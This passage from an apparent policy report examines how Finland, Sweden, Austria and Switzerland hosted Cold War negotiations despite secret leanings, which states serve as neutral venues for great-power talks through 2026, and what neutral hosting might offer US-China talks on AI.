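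The German political scientist Richard Löwenthal usually gets the credit for coining the term "Finlandization", but accounts differ on when he did so. Sariola, in *Finland and Finlandization*, gives 1961. Singleton, in *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*, points to a December 1962 article in the magazine *Encounter*. Löwenthal himself told *Time* in 1974 that it was probably around 1966, but he must have misremembered if Singleton's reference is right.

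Löwenthal was warning about Soviet methods in Europe as a whole, and West German conservatives such as Franz Josef Strauss soon took up the word as a political weapon. The word embarrassed the Finns. Rainio-Niemi's *Puolueettomuus ja suomettuminen* ("Neutrality and Finlandization") describes how it caught on abroad just as Finland's leaders thought they were close to winning Western recognition as a neutral state. People used the term mainly in arguments about West Germany, so it is a poor guide to what Finnish governments did. Two crises, in 1958 and 1961, are better evidence.

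The first crisis had little to do with Finland's 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union. In August 1958 the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a coalition that included conservatives and left out the communists. Moscow withdrew its ambassador without naming a successor and held up trade talks. Fagerholm resigned in December, and in January President Kekkonen met Khrushchev in Leningrad. Khrushchev told him that Finland had the right to choose its governments but that the Soviet Union was entitled to its own opinion of them. Moscow sent a new ambassador soon afterwards.

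The second crisis did involve the treaty, which obliged the two governments to consult if there was a threat of attack through Finland. Finnish leaders feared that such talks would lead to a Soviet military presence. On 30 October 1961, with tension high over Berlin, Moscow made the only request for consultations in the treaty's history. Kekkonen met Khrushchev in Novosibirsk in November and persuaded him to postpone them. Kekkonen's main rival in the coming presidential election withdrew at once, and Kekkonen won easily.

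Some historians suspect that the Soviet note was meant to help Kekkonen. Gromyko said at the time that the note was sent because the Soviet military had long been demanding consultations. The historian Hannu Rautkallio argues that Kekkonen knew about the note beforehand, but the evidence in a summary of his case on the study website Nail IB is thin. It is largely that Kekkonen reacted calmly, which he might have done for other reasons.

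Whatever Kekkonen knew, Soviet pressure had changed Finnish politics twice in three years, and he had gained from it both times. For the next two decades no government took office without his approval, and he usually kept out the main conservative party, which Moscow distrusted. In 1973 parliament extended his term by four years without an election, by 170 votes to 28. Supporters argued that keeping him in office would reassure the Soviet Union while Finland concluded a trade agreement with the European Community. Finland got its agreement, so deferring to Moscow in domestic politics did give it some freedom abroad, but it also weakened Finnish democracy.

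### Kekkonen's contacts, East and West

Kekkonen dealt with Moscow partly through the KGB. Many Finnish politicians had a *kotiryssä*, or "home Russian", a regular contact at the Soviet embassy, and Kekkonen's was the KGB officer Viktor Vladimirov. The politician Erkki Tuomioja, quoted in Wikiwand's *Home Russian*, recalled that Finns sought out these contacts themselves.

Moscow may also have helped Kekkonen into office. Early in 1956, weeks before his narrow first victory, the Soviet Union gave back Porkkala, a military base near Helsinki that it had held since the war. Vladimirov wrote in his memoirs that the embassy had linked the base's return to Kekkonen's election in a note to the Soviet leadership, according to Yle News' *KGB archives set to open up to Finnish researchers*. A retired intelligence officer's recollection is not strong evidence, and Moscow had other reasons to give up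 the base, including the easing of tension that had produced the Austrian State Treaty the year before.

British intelligence got even closer to President Kekkonen. In early 1961 he began studying English intensively with a teacher named Haycraft, who moved into the presidential residence and reported on his life to London. The historian Mikko Virta found documents about this arrangement, according to the University of Helsinki's *British Intelligence influenced Finland’s President Kekkonen through his English Teacher*. Americans also had an indirect connection to Kekkonen from the late 1950s through the CIA's station chief in Helsinki. Virta notes in *Secret back channels in Cold War* that such contacts were common among leaders. Robert Kennedy, the American president's brother, met a Soviet intelligence officer more than fifty times in 1961 and 1962.

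Finland's security police worked mainly against Soviet espionage and routinely told the CIA when new Soviet officials arrived in Helsinki, according to Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada. The KGB tried to infiltrate the force. According to Mainio's *Korkea peli* ("A High-Stakes Game", 2024), a Soviet officer gave that task in 1954 to Vadim Björkelund, the son of Russian émigrés, who worked at various times for the security police, the KGB and the CIA. Gerard Smith was therefore right to warn his SALT delegation about Soviet agents in Helsinki, but Western services were well established there too.

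Self-restraint in the press and publishing is harder to measure, because editors left few records of what they decided not to print. The best-known case is Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*. His usual Finnish publisher turned it down in 1974, and the first volume in Finnish came out in Sweden. Such caution had limits. Literary critics were hostile to novels about Karelia, the region that Finland had lost to the Soviet Union, but the public bought them anyway. Eurozine's *A lion in a cage* reports that Laila Hirvisaari's historical novels sold over four million copies in a country of five million people. Some of the critics may simply have disliked popular fiction.

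### How American officials judged Finland

American officials did not treat Finland as a Soviet mouthpiece, and they also put pressure on it themselves. Jack McFall, ambassador from 1952 to 1955, said in ADST's *Finland Country Reader* that his embassy's main task was to encourage Finnish resistance to Soviet economic pressure. The embassy also stopped Finnish tankers from delivering oil to communist China, using methods he believed were still classified.

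In April 1979 the American vice-president, Walter Mondale, spent a day in Helsinki and sent Carter a mixed report, *Message From Vice President Mondale to President Carter* (Mondale, 1979). He wrote that Kekkonen "clearly was toeing the Soviet line" on the Middle East and had described Soviet leaders as careful and considerate. Kekkonen also asked whether the United States would discuss a Nordic zone free of nuclear weapons. Mondale called this a "non-starter" because the zone would not have covered any Soviet territory, and noted that even Sweden opposed it.

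Overall, though, Mondale thought Finland wanted good relations with Washington. He described Finland's membership of the Nordic Council, a forum of Nordic parliaments and governments, as "a very effective cover" for dialogue with NATO allies. Finland was also open about its own interests. Kekkonen said that a SALT agreement would mean a better life for Finland, and he tried to sell the Americans icebreakers for the Great Lakes.

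Historians still disagree about President Kekkonen, and Lavery (2003) devotes an article, *All of the President's Historians*, to their debate. Finland had more freedom than the usual view allows. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* summarises that view as one of a "quasi-sovereign nation" that could not act without Moscow's approval, but Finland added conditions to the Soviet plan for a European conference in 1969, traded with the West and let its security police work with the CIA. The charge of leaning towards Moscow is partly true of Kekkonen's public diplomacy, and more true of how he chose governments.

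### Sweden's secret partners

Sweden leaned towards the West, but its governments largely hid this. In public, Swedish politicians campaigned for disarmament and criticised great powers that attacked small states. Meanwhile, according to E-International Relations, the armed forces had been preparing since the 1940s for extensive cooperation with NATO, above all with Denmark and Norway. *Had There Been a War* (1994), the report of the government's Commission on Neutrality Policy, examined preparations made between 1949 and 1969 to receive outside military help. Historians disagree about how far these preparations went, and some have asked whether Sweden was really NATO's seventeenth member.

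Such plans did not necessarily break Sweden's promises. If the Soviet Union attacked, Sweden would no longer be neutral and could accept help from anyone. Sweden and the NATO states also had no duty to defend each other. But Sweden planned for help from only one side, and a Soviet general who knew of the plans might have treated Swedish airfields as NATO airfields from the first day of a war.

The intelligence work is harder to excuse, because it went on in peacetime:

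- In 1954 Sweden signed a secret intelligence agreement with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Wilhelm Agrell, a Swedish professor of intelligence analysis, called it "an ongoing alliance relationship in peacetime" in History News Network's *Cold War treaty confirms Sweden was not neutral*.
- A secret air force unit with ties to Denmark and Norway used civilian aircraft to drop infiltrators near the Finnish–Soviet border and to fly NATO operatives out of the country. The Local's *Secret Swedish Cold War ops exposed* (2011) took these details from a Swedish newspaper reporter's archival research.
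- From 1976 Swedish code-breakers worked with those of Denmark, West Germany, the Netherlands and France in a group called Maximator, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

Soviet intelligence had also penetrated Sweden. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel, spied for Moscow for about fifteen years until his arrest in 1963, and was well placed to report on Sweden's contacts with the West.

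### Austria, a showcase for both sides

Bischof, in *Introduction*, calls Austria a "secret ally" of the West during the occupation and beyond. Much of the hard evidence for this dates from before Austria became neutral in 1955. The Americans and the French built a secret network there to resist a Soviet invasion, with arms caches, communications centres and trained agents (Crypto Museum's account of Cold War radio equipment). The United States hid at least 79 caches, most of them around Salzburg in its occupation zone (AP, 1996).

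Some of this continued after the neutrality law. An anti-communist paramilitary organisation, which had CIA money and posed as a hiking and sports club, lasted until 1964. The arms also stayed where they were. When the CIA told Congress about them in the 1990s, the American ambassador apologised that Austria had heard "so late", according to The Independent. This suggests that the government in Vienna did not know about the arms, though some Austrians had certainly helped to put them there.

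The Soviet Union used Austrian territory in the same way. A KGB defector said the Soviets had buried at least six arms depots in southern Austria, the first in 1963, and maintained them until at least 1990. Deseret News' *Austria Is Rocked by Revelations of Secret Soviet Depots on Its Soil* reports that Michael Sika, the head of Austrian public security, confirmed that the depots existed and were suitable for sabotage.

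Austria was openly Western in its economy and political system, but it was also useful to Moscow. The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute's *Cold War* describes neutral Austria as an outpost and "showcase" of the Western world, with over 1,100 kilometres of border with communist states. Soviet leaders used Austria to show other Western countries how they could benefit from becoming neutral. Mueller, in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?*, adds that Soviet doctrine gave neutral states extra duties meant to draw them closer to the Eastern bloc, and that Austrian leaders took care to avoid these duties. The United States was also dissatisfied with Austria in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration disliked its sales of advanced technology to communist countries.

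Austria's interest in hosting was never in doubt, since it had campaigned for the IAEA and then paid for a conference city.

### Switzerland and the export embargo

Switzerland made its main concession to the West over trade. In 1951 the United States wanted it to join a Western embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc, and threatened economic sanctions. According to a US State Department telegram of that July, the Swiss would not show the Americans their complete plans for the most sensitive goods, and the Americans replied that they could not buy a horse if they could examine only "its north end". The American negotiator, Harold Linder, also rejected the Swiss idea of allowing "normal trade", which he read as letting 1951 exports reach twice the level of 1949–50.

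Switzerland gave way and cut the trade under an informal arrangement, the Hotz-Linder agreement. The historian Sacha Zala told Swissinfo (2024) that the government avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper. The agreement's informality mattered later. Switzerland never joined CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated the embargo. In a later assessment, *Switzerland*, CIA analysts complained that Bern would not accept a US customs attaché and refused to consult on sensitive exports, because it considered this tantamount to joining CoCom.

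The Swiss authorities were also spied on. During negotiations in Washington in 1946, American code-breakers intercepted and read messages between the Swiss delegation and its foreign ministry, according to research reported in ACIPSS's *JIPSS co-editor Adrian Hänni talks on Swiss television SRF on US espionage* (2021).

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in Switzerland, made encryption machines and sold them to governments around the world. Some of the machines it exported had deliberately weak encryption. They seemed to work normally, but anyone who knew the flaw could feasibly decrypt intercepted messages. American intelligence had an understanding with the company's Swedish owner from the 1950s. In 1970 the American and West German services secretly bought the firm together, and the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993.

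After journalists revealed the Crypto AG operation in February 2020, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, held an inquiry and questioned 32 current and former officials. It published its findings that November in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), which includes a chronology that separates what the Swiss authorities suspected from what they knew.

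In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and ordered it to weaken machines for foreign customers. The army's signals office advised the police to obtain a suspect machine abroad, but did not get one until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor refute the allegation, although the machine's circuits did not match its manual. The police did not pursue the matter further at the time. The committee found no sign that politicians had obstructed them.

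The case returned in the 1990s, when Iran held a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. Swiss police questioned him and twenty other people connected with the firm, and closed the case in 1995 without finding out who owned the firm. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993, but it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign services behind the company. It used what it had learned to break the codes itself. It later obtained technical details with American consent, and did not tell any defence minister until 2019.

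The committee concluded that this cooperation was legal but made the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for Crypto AG's activities. It criticised the service for keeping the secret from ministers, who should have decided whether good relations with American intelligence mattered more than a criminal investigation. Swissinfo reported that one member, Philippe Bauer, still thought access to the weak machines had served the country, especially when Libya held Swiss hostages.

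Experts quoted by Swissinfo disagree on whether the Crypto AG affair broke Swiss neutrality. Oliver Diggelmann, an international law specialist, calls it a clear violation, because a permanently neutral state may not act as one side's "sidekick" in spying. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel says the question arises only if the authorities knew. The Swiss governments of the Cold War meet Goetschel's test fairly well. They had a credible warning from an insider, but pursued it slowly and failed to prove it. The proven cooperation dates from after the Cold War, so for the years of SALT and the CSCE, Crypto AG is mainly evidence of foreign penetration. Sweden was more compromised in this respect, because its Maximator partners were exchanging details of the weakened Swiss machines while the Swiss government did not know whether they were weak.

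### Why did both superpowers accept them?

All four hosts favored one side over the other, but a host only had to be acceptable, meaning that each superpower preferred it to the other places on offer. Secretary of State Rogers took this view in 1969, when he called Finland a neutral "in the best sense" and added, "There are neutrals and neutrals", according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. He also said that the United States understood Finland's position and approved of it. He probably had difficulty with Swedish neutrality because Sweden openly criticized the Vietnam War, yet Sweden was secretly a much closer partner of the West than Finland was.

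Rogers's remark supports one explanation, which is that both sides could accept a host's leaning if they knew about it and it didn't change. The Americans expected Kekkonen to defer to Moscow on some subjects and allowed for it. The Soviets negotiated in Vienna even though they knew Austria had protested over Hungary and Czechoslovakia. This explanation works less well for secret ties, most of which became public only after the Cold War.

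| Host | Secret tie | Period | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Preparations for Western military help | 1949–69 | Official report in 1994 |
| Sweden | Intelligence agreement with five English-speaking countries | From 1954 | 2013, through Edward Snowden's leaks |
| Austria | American arms caches | From the occupation | 1996 |
| Austria | Soviet arms depots | 1963 to at least 1990 | 1990s |
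| Switzerland | Foreign ownership of Crypto AG | From 1970 | 2020, after rumours in the 1990s |

Moscow probably knew more than the public did about the neutral hosts' secret ties to the West. Stig Wennerström spied for it in Sweden, and in 1988 Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to buy machines from the Swiss firm Crypto AG through third parties, possibly to test them. Spying could even make a host more predictable, because a superpower with a spy in the defence ministry did not have to rely on official assurances.

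Another explanation is that the superpowers balanced one host against another. This fits SALT I well, since those talks alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. But the SALT II negotiators stayed in Geneva and the troop talks never left Vienna, so the superpowers did not always require such a balance to meet on neutral ground.

The best-supported explanation is that the hosts had little power over the results. They took no part in SALT or the talks on troop cuts, and the delegations used their own premises and coding equipment, so a biased host could do little to them. Crypto AG's weak cipher machines were a much greater threat to the smaller states that had bought them than to the Americans or the Soviets. The superpowers objected mainly where neutral states could affect the terms, as when Vorontsov complained about the Belgrade drafts and Washington refused to admit neutral states to the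 troop talks. Gorbachev could accept even Iceland, a NATO member, as host of a meeting in which it took no part.

A neutral host's leaning toward one side did little harm because the host had limited power. Governments wanted to meet in a neutral city because a rival's capital had practical and symbolic drawbacks.

The hosts' interest in keeping the role may also have reassured both sides. Peter and Wentker note that the CSCE let the neutrals be seen as players in the East–West conflict, and a government that cheated one delegation would have risked losing that position. During Mondale's visit in 1979, the Finnish prime minister offered to host the meeting between Carter and Brezhnev, although the Americans were still pressing for Washington. This is good evidence that hosts wanted the role, but much weaker evidence that the superpowers trusted them for that reason. The same ambition also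 exposed hosts to pressure, as the Politburo's plans for Austria in 1970 had shown.

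## Which states can still serve as neutral ground?

During the Cold War, the European neutrals kept most of their military ties to the West secret or informal. Since 1990 they have taken sides more openly. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the European Union in January 1995. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Austria and Switzerland remain outside NATO and are still permanently neutral in law.

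EU members decide on sanctions together, so Austria applied both the EU's first sanctions on Russia, after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and the much wider ones that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Switzerland is not a member, but it "largely adopted" the wider sanctions, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026). In a dispute between Russia and the West, none of the four can now claim to treat both sides alike.

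### Moscow's quarrel with Switzerland

In August 2022 Switzerland asked to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia and Russia's in Ukraine, one of the oldest forms of good offices, because Ukraine had broken off relations with Russia. The Russian foreign ministry refused, saying that Switzerland had "lost the status of a neutral state" and could act neither as a representative nor as a mediator (DW's *Moscow* (2022)).

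Moscow has not applied this judgement consistently. Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Geneva on 17 and 18 February 2026 for their third round of talks that year on ending the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the talks broke off after two hours on the second day without significant progress. On 20 February the Russian ambassador in Bern, Sergey Garmonin, said that Geneva had been chosen purely for logistical reasons. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), he argued that others see a state as neutral only if it treats both sides similarly. But he conceded that Switzerland had stayed within the Hague Conventions of 1907 and could be one venue among others. TASS's *Russia does not see Switzerland as ideal venue for negotiations on Ukraine* adds that he would not accept Switzerland as an "honest broker".

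Switzerland's legal duties as a neutral concern troops and weapons and leave its government free to freeze assets, so Garmonin was complaining about its neutrality policy, not those duties. Switzerland also cut its trade with the Soviet bloc in the 1950s, though only informally, and Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva.

Russia hardened its position in September 2026. Deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko ruled Switzerland out for talks on Ukraine and called it at least an associate member of NATO, according to Kommersant (2026). The next day, ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said the Swiss had heard Moscow's warnings but "did not fully realize that we were serious" (TASS, *Switzerland not being considered for new round of Ukraine talks*).

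The sanctions cannot fully explain this change, because they were already in force when the Russians came to Geneva in February. Grushko spoke less than two weeks before a Swiss vote on a stricter form of neutrality, which would have banned sanctions on warring states unless the United Nations had imposed them. Moscow had urged the Swiss to vote for it, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. Although no document proves the connection, the threat to Geneva's role may have been part of that effort, much as the Politburo had tried in 1970 to use Austria's wish to host conferences.

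On 27 September, 70.1 per cent of Swiss voters and every canton rejected a proposal to tighten constitutional neutrality (Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026)). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said this was not a vote against neutrality and that the government would keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

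### Austria's argument with itself

Austria has not held such a vote, but its politicians disagree about what neutrality is for. In May 2026 the foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that Austria had "never been politically neutral" and that solidarity was the guiding principle within Europe. Kosmo's *Meinl-Reisinger erklärt Neutralität für überholt* links her position to the EU's mutual assistance clause, which obliges members to help one another against armed attack but makes an allowance for those with special defence policies, such as Austria. By October she was calling for an EU army (Heute, *Neutralität schützt nicht*, 2026).

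Some foreign newspapers have read more into this. In Bosnia, Dnevni avaz's *Austrijska ministrica potvrdila* reports that Austria might join NATO, but it quotes the minister as saying only that neutrality alone will not protect the country. The right-wing opposition party FPÖ (2026) accuses her of dismantling neutrality step by step and wants Austria to act as a neutral mediator.

Austrians seem to want both neutrality and closer military ties. *Österreichs Ja-aber-Neutralität* (Huber, 2026) cites yearly University of Innsbruck surveys in which about 80 per cent of respondents see neutrality as part of the national identity. A similar share would support closer military cooperation in the EU. *Neutralität* (Baier, 2026) argues more harshly that neutrality, once a diplomatic tool, has become a taboo subject and a substitute for identity.

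Baier's criticism applies to hosting because a government can keep a neutrality law that its citizens value even if foreign governments no longer see it as a reason to meet there. In August 2025 the Austrian chancellor, Christian Stocker, offered Vienna for a meeting between Putin and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, citing the city's long tradition with international organisations (DW (2025)). The meeting did not take place.

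### Where the great powers have met

The table shows where American presidents held talks with Putin or Xi from 2018 to November 2026, apart from visits to each other's capitals. For 2025 and 2026 it also includes major talks between officials, some of which Ukraine attended. Every meeting with Xi in the table took place around a summit of the G20, a group of large economies, or of APEC, its Asia-Pacific counterpart. Those groups choose their hosts for reasons other than neutrality, so these meetings are weak evidence of which states can serve as neutral ground.

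| Date | Place | Who met | Position of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Helsinki | Trump and Putin | EU member outside NATO |
| December 2018 | Buenos Aires | Trump and Xi | Party to a defence treaty with the United States |
| June 2019 | Osaka | Trump and Xi, and separately Trump and Putin | American ally |
| June 2021 | Geneva | Biden and Putin | Neutral, not part of Western sanctions on Russia |
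| November 2022 | Bali | Biden and Xi | Non-aligned |
| November 2023 | Woodside, near San Francisco | Biden and Xi | American soil |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Party to a defence treaty with the United States |
| February 2025 | Riyadh | American and Russian foreign ministers | No sanctions on Russia |
| February and April 2025 | Istanbul | American and Russian diplomats, on their embassies | NATO member, no sanctions on Russia |
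| May 2025 | Geneva | American and Chinese trade negotiators | Neutral |
| June 2025 | London | American and Chinese trade negotiators | NATO member |
| July 2025 | Stockholm | American and Chinese trade negotiators | NATO member since 2024 |
| August 2025 | Anchorage | Trump and Putin | American soil |
| September 2025 | Madrid | American and Chinese trade negotiators | NATO member |
| October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | American and Chinese trade negotiators | Non-aligned |
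| October 2025 | Busan | Trump and Xi | American ally |
| January and February 2026 | Abu Dhabi | American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations | No sanctions on Russia |
| February 2026 | Geneva | American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations | Neutral, with sanctions on Russia |
| March 2026 | Paris | American and Chinese trade negotiators | NATO member |
| September 2026 | New York | American and Chinese officials, on trade and AI | American soil |
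| November 2026 | Abu Dhabi | American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations | No sanctions on Russia |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump, Xi and Putin | Chinese soil |

The 2018 summit in Helsinki and the 2021 summit in Geneva followed the Cold War pattern. World Politics Review argued that Finland took a gamble by hosting, because people might associate it with a debacle it had no real control over. Swissinfo's *Biden-Putin summit* says Geneva was chosen in 2021 partly because Russia would probably have refused to return to Helsinki, since Finland was working more and more closely with NATO. Another reason was that the United States and Russia both had large missions in Geneva and security staff who knew the city.

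After the invasion of 2022, Russia preferred to meet in countries that had not imposed sanctions on it. Kommersant reports that Moscow has since been unwilling to consider mediation offers from any state that did. Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates imposed no sanctions, although all three have close military ties to the United States and Turkey belongs to NATO. Outside the United States, the only meeting in the table held in a country that had imposed sanctions is the one in Geneva in February 2026.

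The choice of a site for the autumn 2026 talks on Ukraine shows how one party's objection can decide where they are held. In September Zelensky named the Emirates, Turkey and Switzerland as possible hosts, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). In October an American official mentioned Abu Dhabi or Switzerland, while Moscow mentioned only Abu Dhabi (Fakti.bg's *New talks on Ukraine may be held in Abu Dhabi or Switzerland*, 2026). The Russian, American and Ukrainian delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. At the end of the month the Kremlin hoped for another round before the new year, probably in the same city (Sputnik's *Russia Expects Trilateral Russia-US-Ukraine Talks to Resume Before Year-End*, 2026).

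The Abu Dhabi meetings have had somewhat better results than the one in Geneva. The rounds at the start of 2026 ended with an exchange of more than 300 prisoners of war from each side, according to The Moscow Times' *Next Round of Ukraine Talks Set for Next Week in Switzerland* (2026). In the November round, delegates agreed to another large exchange (Global Times' *Kremlin says trilateral talks on Ukraine to take place soon* (2026)). But they came no closer to peace in Abu Dhabi that winter than in Geneva, because Russia demanded that Ukraine withdraw from all of Donbas and Zelensky refused.

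### Neutral between whom?

American and Chinese negotiators chose quite different hosts. They held three of their five trade rounds in 2025 in NATO capitals. In March 2026 they met in a fourth NATO capital, Paris, at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies to which China does not belong (Japan Today's *U.S., China economic chiefs meet in Paris*).

The most telling case is Sweden, which hosted the July 2025 round of US-China trade talks only sixteen months after joining NATO. Russia would hardly have agreed to negotiate with the Americans in Stockholm then. China had less reason to object, because Sweden had joined the alliance out of fear of Russia, and the talks were about issues such as tariffs and export controls. The European hosts were also not clearly on the American side of the tariff dispute, since Trump had raised tariffs on their goods too.

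Geneva's acceptability as a venue also depended on which states were negotiating. American and Chinese negotiators met there for trade talks in May 2025. Later that month, when an American envoy suggested Geneva for talks between Russia and Ukraine, an unnamed source told TASS that the city "cannot be a venue now". Switzerland had imposed sanctions on Russia over the war but had no comparable part in the trade dispute.

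A state can therefore be aligned in one rivalry and acceptable as a host in another. Its suitability depends on what it has done in the particular dispute, for instance whether it has imposed sanctions, sent weapons or promised to fight for one side. By this standard, the Emirates are an acceptable host for talks between Russia and the United States, but probably not for talks between the United States and Iran, which went to war in 2026, because American forces are based there.

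The American–Chinese rounds in NATO capitals were about trade, so they are limited evidence about security talks. China might be much less willing to go to a NATO capital to negotiate over Taiwan or the two countries' nuclear forces.

### Does formal neutrality still matter?

The meetings since 2022 partly support the view that formal neutrality no longer matters. Of the countries in the table that hosted talks in those years, only Switzerland is permanently neutral in law, and Russia later ruled it out as a host. American allies have hosted both Russians and Chinese.

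Leaders have also met without a third country as host. In early August 2025 Putin mentioned the Emirates as a possible place to meet Trump (Connor (2025), in *Ukraine updates*), but a week later they met at an American military base in Alaska. They reached no agreement, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Lavrov* (2026). In November 2026 Xi hosted both men in Shenzhen, though China was a nuclear power and a party to the talks. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), he declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the formula that Reagan and Gorbachev had adopted in Geneva in 1985.

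The best reply to this view is that neutrality was always just part of what a host offered. Delegations still need embassies, secure buildings and a guarantee that everyone can enter and leave. Garmonin's explanation of the February talks supports this. Russia denied that Switzerland was neutral but still used Geneva when the city suited all three delegations' schedules.

Access has become harder for leaders since March 2023, when the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. The court's member states, including Switzerland and Austria, have a duty to arrest him. In August 2025 Cassis said that Switzerland could use a rule granting immunity to a wanted person who comes for a peace conference and not for personal reasons (Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025)). With a published rule, a visitor can know in advance how he will be treated.

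But the rule covers only Swiss territory, and a Russian aircraft would have to cross other countries to get there. In an interview with TASS, the Swiss politician Guy Mettan warned that it could be intercepted. He called the chance of a meeting between Putin and Zelensky in Geneva "practically zero" unless Switzerland eased some sanctions or suspended its application of the court's treaty. The United States and China do not belong to the court, so neither had a duty to arrest Putin in Alaska or Shenzhen. The Emirates, Turkey and Saudi Arabia are not members either.

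Predictable law matters more for permanent organisations than for short meetings. Poland, which chaired the OSCE in 2022, refused to admit the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, to that year's ministerial meeting in Łódź. Two months later, Austria gave visas to Russian members of parliament who were under EU sanctions to attend the OSCE's parliamentary assembly in Vienna. Both countries applied the same sanctions, but Austria, as the organisation's host, had committed itself to admitting delegates, and its government said this required it to issue the visas.

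A Gulf government can admit a delegation just as quickly, and its assurances are probably enough for a two-day round of talks. An organisation that expects to stay for decades also has to consider what a later government might do. Russia has objected to Western sanctions for years but remains in both the IAEA and the OSCE, and its diplomats still work in Vienna.

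## Which features of neutral hosting could apply to talks on AI?

The United States and China have used neutral ground for talks on artificial intelligence (AI) at least once, in May 2024, when their officials met behind closed doors in Geneva. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) describes the meeting as the first of its kind and reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to it near San Francisco the year before. The Americans complained about "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. When the two governments resumed the talks in 2026, they met in the United States.

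Cold War leaders also tended to hold a first meeting on neutral ground and visit each other later. But two meetings are weak evidence of a pattern, and the 2026 session took place in the United States because it was part of a round of trade talks there.

### Where the American–Chinese talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The former officials Chow interviewed thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the first session had taken place as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

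Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

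The channel is still mostly a plan. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, noted in September that the White House had not said when it would start or which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

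Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models (trained AI systems, such as those behind chatbots) before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the session would take place on 27 November but did not name a place. No public report of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December.

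Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military action.

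The SALT delegations spent a year turning a similarly vague understanding, reached in May 1971, into agreements. The United States and China have no comparable delegations working on AI.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations offers a wider channel. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without recommending policies. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. The first session was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI.

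The United States opposes the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can therefore study AI with China's support, but the United States has not given it a mandate to prepare an agreement.

No neutral government has yet hosted a sustained negotiation on AI, so any lessons from Helsinki, Vienna or Geneva are inferences from history. The five features of Cold War hosting differ in how well they apply to AI talks.

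### Entry for every delegation

Austria's agreement with the IAEA required it to admit delegates even from governments it did not recognise. A state hosting talks on AI could make the same promise with little difficulty.

The promise would have to cover more people, because much of the expertise is in private companies. Engineers from an American developer, a Chinese cloud provider and a Dutch equipment maker are not diplomats and may not qualify for a national delegation's privileges. A host could solve this by extending the agreement to anyone a participating government or the organisation nominates.

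A neutral host could not decide what visiting engineers may legally tell each other. American law treats sharing certain controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in the same room. An Austrian visa or a Swiss grant of immunity would not release an American engineer from that law. Seismologists could send their instruments abroad, but a test laboratory in Geneva with advanced American chips might need an American licence before Chinese researchers could use them, even remotely. The talks would therefore need permission from the delegates' own governments, which matters more here than entry to the host country.

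### Long technical talks away from the press

SALT delegations met for months at a time in Helsinki and Vienna and told journalists almost nothing. The official US-Chinese dialogue on AI has so far been a short item in trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, neither of whom specializes in AI.

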